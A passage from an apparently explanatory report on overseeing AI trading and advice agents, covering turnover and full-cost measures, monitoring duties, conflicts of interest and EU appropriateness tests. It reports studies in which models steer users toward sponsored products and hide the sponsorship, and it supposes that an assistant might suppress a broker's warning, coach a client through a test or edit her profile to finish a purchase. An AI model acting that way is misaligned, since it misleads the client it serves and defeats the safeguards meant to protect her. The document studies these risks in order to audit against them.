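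Now suppose that Ana's agent buys $64,000 of securities in six months, in an account that averages $16,000. Her annualised turnover is

$64,000 × 2 ÷ $16,000 = 8.

If each purchase and later sale together cost 1%, the yearly cost and the ratio are

$128,000 × 1% = $1,280

$1,280 ÷ $16,000 = 8%.

Turnover is above its warning level, but the cost ratio is less than half of its warning level. A program that raised an alert only when both were high would miss this account. Ana's profile makes the series look worse, because she is a first-time investor with no speculative aims. Her cost ratio of 8% is also close to the 8.7% in the earlier case. If her investments earn 5% before trading costs, she makes $800, pays $1,280 in costs and loses $480 over the year.

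Annualising can also cause false alarms. If the agent invests all $16,000 in its first month and does nothing else, annualising that month gives a turnover of 12. The deployer can avoid this by leaving out the first investment of new money. In the example above, that would reduce the six months' purchases to $48,000 and the turnover to exactly 6.

### Whether the levels suit cheap, fast trading

The cost ratio equals turnover multiplied by the cost of a round trip, meaning a purchase and later sale. A turnover of 6 therefore produces a cost ratio of 20% only when a round trip costs about 3.3%, which was plausible for a broker who charged a commission on every trade. At a round-trip cost of 0.1%, an agent could turn the account over 200 times a year before the ratio reached 20%.

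Language models that trade every day can reach very high turnover. In *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), five models each managed a simulated $1 million portfolio of large US shares and could rebalance on each of 44 trading days. Turnover was about 22 to 44, counting both purchases and sales. Halving those figures and scaling them to a year gives roughly 60 to 125, at least ten times the customary warning level. Trading costs reduced returns by 1 to 2.6 percentage points over the 44 days, which would be about 6% to 15% over a year. The turnover test would therefore have flagged all five portfolios, although none would have reached the 20% cost level.

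The two models with the highest turnover returned less than an S&P 500 index fund after costs. Two others beat the fund comfortably, although their turnover was also far above 6, so high turnover doesn't prove that trading was pointless. Each result comes from a single run over one short period, and the simulation left out the effect of the agents' own orders on prices, so real costs could be higher.

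Small charges matter more when trading is more frequent. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) compared language-model trading systems with cryptocurrency benchmarks. Four systems had a yearly turnover of about 150 to 190, and a trading cost of 0.1% cut their Sharpe ratios by a quarter to a third. The same cost barely affected a fifth system, which had a turnover of 14.

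Trading can lose money even when it is free. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) reported on a platform they run, where users' agents trade leveraged cryptocurrency contracts, mostly in practice accounts. Over seven weeks the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee, and they would have lost $148,000 with no fee. In a later sample, positions held for a day or more made a small gain, while those held for under an hour lost money. Leveraged crypto is very different from Ana's mixed fund, but the result suggests that a deployer shouldn't judge a series of trades by its fees alone.

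Ordinary customers can now use this kind of trading. Robinhood opened its trading agents to about 29 million customers in September (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can set an agent to trade every morning when certain conditions hold, or to run a strategy overnight. Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice. If Robinhood is right, nobody owes these customers a quantitative suitability check, although their accounts may need one most.

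FINRA is also removing an older restraint on fast trading in small accounts. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) replaced the rules that counted a customer's day trades and required "pattern day traders" to keep at least $25,000 in a margin account (an account that allows borrowing). The new margin standards have no such minimum, so the change removes an obstacle for somebody with $16,000. The standards took effect on 4 June 2026, and firms have until October 2027 to phase them in.

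### Measures for an automated account

A deployer should keep both traditional ratios, because regulators and courts know them, and add measures for the harms they miss.

| Measure | Calculation | Harm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Purchases over 12 months, without the first investment of new money, ÷ average equity | Repeated replacement of the portfolio |
| Full cost | Commissions, spreads, tax and the agent's fees ÷ average equity | Costs that never appear as a commission |
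| Quick reversals | Share of purchases that the agent sells within 30 days | In-and-out trading |
| Concentration | Largest exposure to one company or sector, including what the funds hold | Many small purchases of the same risk |
| Claimed benefits | Sum of the gains the agent predicted for its trades | Reasons that are plausible only one at a time |

Full cost matters most when commissions are zero. Suppose Ana's agent still buys $128,000 of securities a year, but the only trading charge is the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price, at 0.1% for each purchase and later sale. The spread costs $128 and her subscription to the agent costs $120. If the sales produce $1,500 of taxable gains and she pays 20% on them, she also owes $300. The total is

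$128 + $120 + $300 = $548,

or 3.4% of her equity, in an account that paid no commission. An auditor should also calculate the ratio without the tax, since some of it may only have come early. Some agents also charge for the computing they use. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that this will be negligible for most transactions, but a strategy that does research all night could cost more.

Quick reversals have their own line in the table because FINRA calls in-and-out trading a "hallmark" of excessive trading, and it can justify a finding of excessive trading without either ratio. The 30-day period is a choice, and a deployer could defend a longer one. On concentration, FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, a summary of examination findings, criticises recommendations of complex or risky products that exceed a firm's own limits or take up too much of a customer's liquid wealth.

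The last measure extends the switching test from one trade to many. An agent may be able to defend the claim that one switch will add a percentage point to Ana's yearly return. If it makes that claim eight times in a year, the claims add up to an extra eight points, which no mixed fund is likely to deliver. FINRA also considers it a red flag when a broker records the same reasons for different types of customer. A language model may often repeat reasons this way, and a program can search for the duplicates.

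Ordinary code should calculate these measures before each order and stop any order that would take an account past a review level, in addition to enforcing any trading cap the client has set. Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute. Barton and colleagues had agents state how far a price could move before the exchange would close their position. Agents that did so took positions as large as before, and the exchange closed more of their positions.

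Choosing the cost level that triggers a review requires judgement. At an expected return of 5%, a full cost of 1% takes a fifth of the gain, so a deployer might ask a person to review any account like Ana's whose full cost exceeds 1%.

### When a firm has to keep watching

Whether a firm must check an account between trades depends on the service it sells. An adviser must, but a broker that recommends a fund to Ana doesn't have to review the fund again unless it has agreed to, according to the legal news site JD Supra's summary of the SEC's 2019 decisions.

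If a broker agrees to monitor a customer's account, the SEC treats each review that ends without a trade as an implicit recommendation to hold, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Regulation Best Interest covers that recommendation. An app that promises to "keep an eye on your portfolio" may well have agreed to monitor it. If its agent reviews the account every trading day, it could make about 250 recommendations a year without proposing a trade. The deployer should therefore state what the agent monitors and how often. An auditor can then compare that statement with the marketing and the agent's log.

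In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice can choose whether to assess suitability at least once a year, but it must tell the client in advance whether it will. A portfolio manager must assess whether every trade is suitable, and its periodic reports must explain how the investments fit the client's preferences and objectives. The suitability rules set no turnover threshold, so they restrain repeated trading mainly by requiring a cost-benefit test for each switch between investments.

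An annual review was reasonable for an adviser who met clients once a year. An agent with an annual turnover of 100 could replace the whole portfolio about twice a week. A better schedule for software would depend on activity as well as the calendar, such as a review whenever purchases since the last one reach half the value of the account.

### What should trigger a reassessment

Some events should prompt a review whatever the schedule says.

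| Trigger | How a program can detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | A new entry in the client profile, or a bank transaction that conflicts with it | Confirm the fact, then repeat the suitability test |
| A market loss | The account falls below a level set in advance | Ask whether the client's needs or tolerance have changed |
| A product change | A new fee, objective or risk rating in the fund's documents | Compare the fund with its alternatives again |
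| A model update | The deployer's release log | Run the old and new models on the same profiles |
| An expired profile | The expiry date of a mandatory fact | Stop new recommendations and ask for the fact |

A changed fact can affect money that the agent has already invested. If the roofer raises his price from $15,000 to $22,000, Ana has only $9,000 free for the long term, and she needs $7,000 from her fund to pay for the roof. The agent should tell her while the bill is still a year away, so that she can choose when to sell.

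Market losses need more care, because an agent may respond to one by selling. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents on past market data and found that they sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. If Ana's $16,000 falls to $13,000, the agent should ask whether she still expects to leave the money alone until she is 68. If she does, and nothing else has changed, the fall alone is a weak reason to sell. If she is losing sleep over it, she has learned something about her risk tolerance that she couldn't have known when she answered the questionnaire, and the agent should record it.

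If a model update sets a target of 60% in shares and Ana currently holds 75%, the agent will try to sell $2,400 of her shares. The deployer could block trades that result only from the update until a person has reviewed the difference. If the reviewer finds that the old model was wrong, Ana should be told.

Every trigger should start a review, which may or may not lead to a trade. Otherwise, sensitive triggers will cause the excessive trading that the deployer wanted to prevent. When Ana's profile expires, for instance, the agent should ask her a question rather than sell her fund.

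### Many agents making the same move

A trade that suits each client can still cause problems if many agents make it at once. Mills warns that firms relying on similar models and data may make similar decisions about investments, lending or prices at the same time, which could amplify market movements. Firms told his review that they depend on a core group of American models and a few large cloud providers. He presents this herding as a risk that may emerge and gives no example of agents causing it.

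He also considers what might happen if enough people delegated their finances to agents that constantly look for a better deal. Money could then move continuously between providers, which could in theory change the pricing of savings and insurance.

A deployer can count how many of its own clients receive the same recommendation on the same day, but it can't see what other firms' agents are doing. Mills therefore wants supervisors to monitor correlations between firms, map the models and infrastructure they share, and stress-test how their systems behave together.

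## Removing or controlling conflicts of interest

Fund Y costs Ana about $120 a year more than fund X and holds the same investments. Suppose fund Y's manager also pays the agent's deployer 0.50% a year of whatever the agent's users invest in the fund. The deployer would then earn $80 a year if the agent put Ana's $16,000 in fund Y and nothing if it chose fund X, so it would earn more from the choice that is worse for her.

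### Four responses to a conflict

A firm can disclose a conflict to the client. It can mitigate the conflict by weakening the incentive or its influence, for instance by paying its salespeople the same for every fund. It can eliminate the conflict by refusing the payment that creates it. The law can also prohibit the arrangement.

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest relies heavily on disclosure. A broker must disclose all material facts about its conflicts in writing, no later than when it makes a recommendation. It must also have policies to identify and at least disclose every conflict associated with a recommendation. If the broker offers a limited menu, such as only its own funds, it must also prevent the menu from leading to recommendations that put the broker's interests first. The rule effectively bans only sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards that depend on selling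 specific securities, or types of security, within a limited period.

Berman, Pinedo and Russo (2019) note in a law firm memorandum that the rule does not require a broker's recommendations to be free of conflicts. In an August 2022 bulletin, SEC staff reminded firms that the obligation often goes beyond disclosure, according to the law firm Sidley (2022). They also suggested avoiding pay incentives for selling particular products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC warns brokers, advisers to make ongoing efforts to identify, mitigate conflicts* (2022).

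The duty to mitigate is hard to apply to software. It covers conflicts that give "a natural person" at the broker an incentive to put the broker's interest, or their own, ahead of the customer's. A salesperson on commission has such an incentive, but an agent isn't paid. If the $80 goes straight to the company, the duty may not apply, although it could if a product manager's bonus depends on fund revenue. The ban on sales contests has a similar gap, because a campaign setting that lifts fund Y in the agent's ranking until the end of March has much the same effect as a contest without awarding anyone a prize. A cautious deployer would treat any such setting like a commission.

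Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an American investment adviser's duty of loyalty requires it to either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser that already receives payments can't just say that it "may" receive them. If a conflict is too complicated for the client to understand, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until the client can understand it.

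In the EU, MiFID II requires firms to prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and Delegated Regulation 2017/565 lets them rely on disclosure only as a last resort. Article 24 of the directive also restricts inducements, which are payments or benefits from third parties. A firm that manages portfolios or calls its advice independent may not keep them, apart from minor non-monetary benefits, and must pass any money on to the client. Other firms may keep a payment that is designed to improve the service and doesn't impair their duty to act in the client's best interest. They must tell the client beforehand how much the payment is or how they calculate it. A firm might justify a payment by offering funds from many unrelated managers, or by reviewing suitability every year.

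| Deployer's service | What it must do about the $80 |
|---|---|
| US broker's recommendation | Disclose it in writing and still put Ana's interest first |
| US investment adviser | Obtain Ana's informed consent, or give it up |
| EU portfolio management or independent advice | Pass it on to Ana |
| EU advice that is not independent | Keep it only if it improves the service, leaves the duty to Ana intact and she knows the amount |

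Passing the payment on to Ana removes the deployer's incentive but doesn't make fund Y a good choice. She would pay $152 a year in charges for fund Y and get $80 back, for a net cost of $72, compared with $32 for fund X. The duty to weigh costs still applies even if she consents to the payment.

### Where a conflict can enter an agent

A human adviser's conflicts are mostly in the pay arrangements, where a compliance officer knows to look. An agent has more places for them.

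| Entry point | How fund Y could gain |
|---|---|
| Training objectives | The developer rewards the model for revenue or completed sales |
| System instructions | Hidden text tells the model to favour "partner" funds |
| Products searched | The agent's list leaves out fund X |
| Questions to the client | The agent asks about a feature that only fund Y has, and never about cost |
| Ranking | The formula gives weight to the deployer's margin |
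| Paid placement | Fund Y's manager buys the top position |
| Default settings | New accounts start in fund Y unless the user objects |
| Client data | The deployer infers that Ana rarely compares prices and shows her dearer funds |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer puts before every conversation. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing these prompts, observes that companies rarely disclose them, partly for legitimate reasons such as protection against attacks. Users therefore can't tell whether a prompt puts the company's interests ahead of theirs.

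The set of products searched can matter even more, because later steps cannot restore a fund that the search left out. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the related point that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer the user towards products that pay the provider.

Conflicts of interest already affect ordinary recommendation software. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 audit by Dash and colleagues, which found that Amazon's recommenders favoured its own private-label products over comparable ones from other sellers. The paper adds that outside auditors can examine only so much when the ranking is proprietary and the platform controls their access. Auditors of a financial agent will therefore need access to its internal workings.

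Client data is an unusual source of conflicts of interest because the suitability rules themselves require the agent to collect it. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare the deployer to a lawyer, who breaches the duty of loyalty by trading on what a client has revealed, even if the client loses nothing. They would let companies use an agent's data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.

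### Schwab's cash allocation

Schwab's robo-adviser shows how a default setting can generate revenue for the firm. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the service advertised that it charged no advisory or hidden fees. Its disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 attributed the share of cash in each portfolio to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". But Schwab's own analyses showed that, in most market conditions, holding that cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk.

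Schwab made money by moving clients' cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out, and keeping the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that the SEC found Schwab had set the share of clients' portfolios held in cash to make up for charging no advisory fee.

The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). At the top of that range, Ana's $16,000 would have included $4,704 in cash. If the bank earned two percentage points more on its loans than it paid her, it would have made

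$4,704 × 2% ≈ $94

a year from her, or about 0.6% of her account.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including about $52 million in disgorged gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, and they agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. The SEC charged them with failing to disclose how they allocated clients' money, not with holding cash. Many sensible portfolios hold some cash, so a suitability check on any one client might well have found nothing wrong. The conflict arose at the firm level, when staff chose the cash percentages. An auditor would have found it much sooner in the firm's internal analyses than in a client's file.

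### What models do when a sponsor pays

A sentence or two in the system prompt can produce a similar result in language models. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. Each model then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

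Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose details suggested wealth and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. So a profile that an agent builds to serve a user can also affect how often it recommends sponsored options to that user.

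Telling a model to put the customer first was an unreliable remedy. Many models improved, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, and often did so more than 90% of the time.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight that had no sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A check for false statements alone would have missed these omissions, because the researchers found no false statements about either flight.

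The travel blog View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were following instructions, so their behavior is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its real users. It also objects that the cheapest flight isn't always best for the user, since some people would pay more for a better airline. Both objections are fair, but they don't help a deployer much, because the deployer writes the instructions and fund Y has no advantage comparable to a better airline.

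Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1.0% and zero respectively. In a test of a riskier product, the system prompt promoted payday lenders and the user described financial distress. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders favourably or by name in all 200 trials.

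All these models have newer successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents on sale now. More recent work suggests that a mild instruction doesn't always matter. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used one model to ask a simulated shopper a question and a separate process to pick between two products. Only the questioning model was told which product had a sponsor. A mild commercial instruction changed none of the 40 choices. When Li instructed the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's, the sponsored product's share rose from 40% to 70%. The process that picked the product responded properly to the information it received, and an AI judge found all 20 sampled answers consistent with the evidence in the conversation.

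Li used artificial shoppers and products, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to real customers, but the method does. A deployer could keep its ranking code unbiased and still favour fund Y by asking Ana whether she would like a well-known manager and never mentioning charges.

A marketplace can also influence an agent that is loyal to its user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight products on a page and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. The three models they tested tended to avoid products marked "Sponsored" but favoured those with the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge. By the study's estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as the same product directly below it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.4 times. Telling an agent to ignore position did little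 to reduce this effect. A fund platform that wanted to sell influence over agents would therefore do better to sell places in the top row than labelled advertisements. To prevent this, a deployer should shuffle the list before its model reads it.

Some model preferences involve no payment. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that, across seven models, consistent preferences for certain shares, such as Apple and Microsoft, persisted after attempts to remove the bias. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents could choose freely between the software kits of two AI companies. Claude chose the kit from Anthropic, its developer, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the rival kit was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude mostly didn't. A developer that sold its own funds would have reason to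 worry that its model favoured them, even if no one had instructed it to.

### Why telling the client does little

Suppose the agent recommends fund Y and discloses that the deployer receives 0.50% a year from the fund's manager. To use this disclosure, Ana would have to know that fund X exists, holds the same investments and costs less. If the agent shows her only fund Y, she has a reason to be suspicious but nothing to compare the fund with. The disclosure helps her even less if she is an observer, because she may have read it once, when she opened the account, and approved none of the purchases since.

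A label may change little even when people see the alternatives. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
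|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People in the persuasion groups were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1, so the experiment doesn't show that they ended up with books they disliked. A free e-book also matters much less than $16,000. But tastes in books differ, so a sponsored title may be as good as any other, whereas fund Y is the same product at a higher price.

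The comparison table that Maier and colleagues tested suggests a better form of disclosure. Their models already had information about both flights, and asking for a table made them show the two side by side. A deployer could have the agent make such comparisons automatically, telling Ana, "This fund pays us $80 a year. A fund with the same holdings would cost you $120 less and pays us nothing." A company that had to disclose this would probably switch to fund X. But the table is only as good as the list of products behind it, and it doesn't help a user who has stopped looking.

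### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule under which disclosure alone would not have been enough. The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, according to JD Supra. As set out in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), it would have applied to brokers and advisers that used technology to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investment behaviour or outcomes. A firm would have had to:

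1. evaluate each such technology it used with investors and identify any conflicts,
2. determine whether a conflict placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests,
3. eliminate that conflict or neutralise its effect, and
4. keep written policies and records of this work.

The SEC worried that an algorithm might steer investors towards investments that earn the firm more, or learn from data that already favours those investments, and then quickly send the same biased advice to many people through a chatbot or app. The proposal also covered design features that prompt investors to act quickly and with less information, even when the firm recommends nothing.

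Critics objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. The definition covered lookup tables and correlation matrices as well as machine learning, according to *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Dechert. A commentary on Mondaq argued that the definitions could cover almost every client communication, and noted that firms would have to test each technology annually. The Insured Retirement Institute complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

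The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would need to issue a new proposal for any later attempt.

The critics had a point about lookup tables, because a rule that treats a spreadsheet like a trading agent will require a lot of compliance work for spreadsheets. A narrower rule, limited to software that selects or ranks investments for a client, would have avoided most of that objection. It would also have kept the useful idea of neutralising a conflict, which lets a firm keep its payment if it can show that the payment did not affect the advice. Without the rule, American firms still owe their existing duties for recommendations and advice, but a design that nudges customers to trade without recommending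 anything can fall outside Regulation Best Interest.

### Loyalty by design

Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests products, wants to build agents with fewer conflicts from the start. Its *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* treats the software and the organisation that runs it as a single "agentic system", which addresses the problem that software can't owe anyone a duty. The consumer gives authority to the organisation, which agrees to act for her. The organisation operates the agent, which deals with shops and banks on her behalf.

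The framework asks for guarantees at five levels:

- **Governance.** The organisation's own rules put consumers' interests first.
- **Data stewardship.** The organisation uses a consumer's data only for her direct benefit.
- **Instructions and tooling.** The agent's instructions and tools follow her preferences and exclude self-dealing.
- **Communication between agents.** The agent makes clear for whom it acts and within what limits.
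- **Identity and payments.** The agent can prove who authorised it and pay securely.

Governance probably matters most, because an organisation that takes no money from fund managers has no payment to hide in a prompt. It also costs the most, because someone still has to pay for the agent. Schwab's clients paid through their cash holdings instead of an advisory fee. Consumer Reports offers the framework as a starting point for discussion and reports no test of an agent built this way. A commercial deployer could adopt most of the guarantees, but an auditor would need more specific requirements to check.

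### A register of payments

The deployer should list every benefit that it or an affiliate could receive from the agent's actions. The list should include indirect benefits, such as the interest margin at an affiliated bank, free computing or early access to data. The entry for fund Y would give the manager's name, the rate of 0.50% a year, the date the agreement began and the people who can see the entry.

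An auditor can compare the register with the deployer's accounts. If users hold $20 million in fund Y, the accounts should show about $100,000 a year from its manager. The deployer would need to explain any income without a matching entry and any entry without matching income. This check would miss a favour that never appears in the accounts, such as a promise of future business.

### Ranking code without revenue data

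The software that questions Ana, searches for funds, ranks them and writes the recommendation should have no access to the register. An auditor can verify this from access permissions and from a log of what each component received. Li's experiment is a good reason to apply this restriction to the questioning as well as the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the purpose of a task affects a model's work even when the purpose should make no difference. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* found that, in financial prediction tasks, telling models how someone would use their output biased measures meant to be neutral.

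Separation has limits because a model may still pick up information that the deployer withheld. It may have learned in training which funds belong to the deployer's parent company, or it may infer a payment from a "partner" tag in the product data. The auditor should therefore also read current and past system prompts and the written definition of whatever the developer rewarded in training. If that reward includes revenue, training may have biased the model toward revenue before the deployer introduced any separation.

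### Swapping the payments

The most direct test is to move the payment from one product to the other and see whether the recommendation moves with it. For Ana, the tester runs the whole task twice with the same client profile, funds and charges. In the first run fund Y pays the deployer 0.50% a year, and in the second fund X does. Fund X charges only 0.20%, so a capable model might notice that the fund would be paying out more than it charges. The tester can avoid this by saying the money comes from the manager's marketing budget.

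| Fund Y pays | Fund X pays | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks X | Agent picks X | The payment made no difference, and Ana gets the cheaper fund |
| Agent picks Y | Agent picks X | The agent follows the payment |
| Agent picks Y | Agent picks Y | The payment made no difference, but something else favours the dearer fund |
| Agent picks X | Agent picks Y | The agent avoids whichever fund pays, even at Ana's expense |

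Only the first row is a good result. In the third row, the agent passes the swap test but fails the cost comparison, and the cause could be its training or a default. The fourth result is plausible given how the models in the mock shop reacted to "Sponsored" labels. Because a model's answers vary, the tester has to repeat both runs and compare how often the agent picks each fund.

If the ranking code has no access to payments, changing an entry in the register will change nothing and the agent will pass automatically. The tester should therefore make the same change everywhere the payment could leave a trace, including the system prompt, campaign settings and product tags, and start from the agent's first question to Ana. The scoring also needs checking by hand. An early version of Maier and colleagues' software measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% where the original study implied about 65%,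 because the model that judged the answers ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

Swapping payments in test data would not have exposed Schwab's cash allocation, because people had set the percentages before any client arrived. For settings like these, the auditor must find out who chose the number and which revenue forecasts they had seen. The auditor can also use the dates in the register to compare real clients' investments before and after a payment begins. If fund Y's share of new investments jumps in the month its manager starts paying, and neither its charges nor its holdings have changed, the deployer needs to explain the increase.

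## Setting limits, giving warnings and obtaining consent

Suppose Ana connects a general-purpose assistant to her account at a European broker and asks it to find "something with more growth". The assistant picks a fund that doubles an index's daily return and sends the broker an order for $5,000. The broker didn't recommend the fund, so it doesn't have to apply the suitability test, which the fund would fail. Ana's only protections are the narrower appropriateness test and any limits she has set on the assistant.

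### The appropriateness procedure

The steps below combine Article 25(3) of MiFID II with ESMA's *Guidelines On certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022).

1. The firm decides whether the test applies. It covers services other than advice and portfolio management, unless the order qualifies as execution-only. A client who is only selling what she holds doesn't need it. A firm may also choose to run the test on simple products.
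2. The firm explains in plain language that it has to assess the client and that accurate answers are in her interest. It should not suggest that she is the one who decides what is appropriate.
3. It asks about her knowledge and experience of that type of product, with more searching questions for complex or risky ones. If it will also lend her money for the trade, it has to consider whether she understands the combination.
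4. It judges whether she can understand the risks.
5. If she can't, it warns her that the product is inappropriate. If her answers are missing or unreliable, it warns her that it cannot tell.
6. She may ask to go ahead after either warning, and the firm may accept or refuse.
7. The firm keeps a record. Under Article 56 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), this must include the result, any warning, whether the client asked to proceed and, where applicable, whether the firm agreed.

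National supervisors must make every effort to comply with the guidelines. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2026) lists the Belgian and Bulgarian supervisors among those that comply.

An auditor can check most of this procedure from records. Its main weakness is its narrow scope. ESMA tells firms to consider only knowledge and experience, and not to let clients believe that the test also covers their finances. An order for $30,000 that would use up the roof money therefore gets the same result as one for $300.

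The package that the European Parliament rejected in November would have tightened the sixth step. According to Linklaters, it would have let a firm proceed after a warning only if the client expressly asked it to. Firms can already choose to require an express request, and they have good reason to do so with agents.

### Weak questions, retakes and vague warnings

ESMA wrote its guidelines with human clients in mind, including those who overestimate themselves or keep trying until they pass, and an agent changes both problems.

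| Fault | What ESMA suggests | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The client ticks a box to say she understands the product | Ask multiple-choice questions or describe a scenario | The model knows the right answer whether or not Ana does |
| The client retakes the questionnaire until she passes | Limit attempts, vary the questions or impose a cooling-off period | The agent will probably pass the first time |
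| The client upgrades her profile just before buying | Look for updates that come too often or too close together, and escalate them | The agent may edit the profile as one more step towards finishing its task |
| The warning says a product "may not be appropriate" | State plainly that it is inappropriate, or that the firm can't tell | The agent may not pass the warning on |

Firms sometimes offer training to clients who fail the test. ESMA accepts this if the firm then tests the client again and the training doesn't simply rehearse the answers. An assistant could tutor Ana well, since it can explain leverage in as many ways as she needs. But if it has already seen the broker's questions, it could easily coach her only on those. The broker would do better to draw its questions from a large set and change the numbers each time.

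### Unsolicited orders, options and discretion in the United States

American rules have no general counterpart to the appropriateness test. When a customer orders a share or a fund that the broker did not recommend, the broker generally doesn't have to find out whether she understands it. Brokers often mark such orders "unsolicited", but the mark is little use as evidence if the chat log shows that the broker's own agent suggested the purchase.

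Options are the main exception. FINRA Rule 2360 requires a broker to give the customer a standard document on the risks, learn the essential facts about her and approve her account for options trading before it accepts an order. Those facts include her finances and objectives, so the American check is broader than the European one in this respect. But it applies mainly to the account, so once Ana is approved for a type of options trading, her assistant can place many orders without anyone assessing her again.

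The doubled fund is not an options contract, so the assistant could buy it from an American broker without this check. In 2019 the SEC proposed that brokers must have a reasonable basis to believe a customer could evaluate the risks of leveraged funds before accepting her order for one, even if she had chosen it herself. Many individual investors objected that this would restrict their choices, and in 2020 the SEC decided not to adopt the requirement.

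Under FINRA Rule 3260, a broker can trade without asking the customer each time only if the customer has authorised a "stated individual" in writing beforehand and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The rule makes a limited exception when the customer has already chosen the security and the amount and leaves only the price and timing to the broker. Software is not an individual, so a broker that runs its own trading agent should name an employee who is responsible for the agent's trades. The rule doesn't cover an outside assistant that trades through a customer's account, because the broker isn't exercising discretion.

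### Whose knowledge counts

The appropriateness test usually assumes that the person who answers the questions and reads the warning will also bear the loss. Like the suitability test, it has an exception for clients with a representative, but the representative must be human, so Ana's own knowledge counts, not her assistant's. ESMA expects firms that let clients appoint a representative to explain clearly in writing how this affects the clients' protection.

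Leaving software out of the exception also makes practical sense. Any leading model can explain how daily leverage works, so a broker that tested the assistant instead of the client would hardly ever issue a warning.

It is less clear whether the assistant may fill in the form for Ana. The closest guidance covers forms that the firm fills in from a client's past trades. The firm may use only objective and reliable information, and the client must be able to correct every answer. By analogy, the assistant could report that Ana has never traded, provided she can check the entry. It should leave the knowledge questions to her, because its answers would reflect its own knowledge instead of hers.

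A broker may struggle to tell who answered, but it can look for inconsistent answers. ESMA gives the example of a client who seems to know more about complex bonds than about ordinary ones. The broker should also follow up when a customer with no trading history answers ten questions on leverage perfectly in four seconds. A slower perfect score might come from a well-read beginner, so the broker should ask before drawing a conclusion.

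The warning almost certainly has to reach Ana. Article 25(3) requires the firm to warn the client, and ESMA expects it to take reasonable steps to make sure she receives and understands the warning. An assistant that is trying to complete a purchase may confirm the warning without showing it to her. The broker could argue that she chose to receive her messages through an assistant, much as other people use an email program, but an email program would show her the warning.

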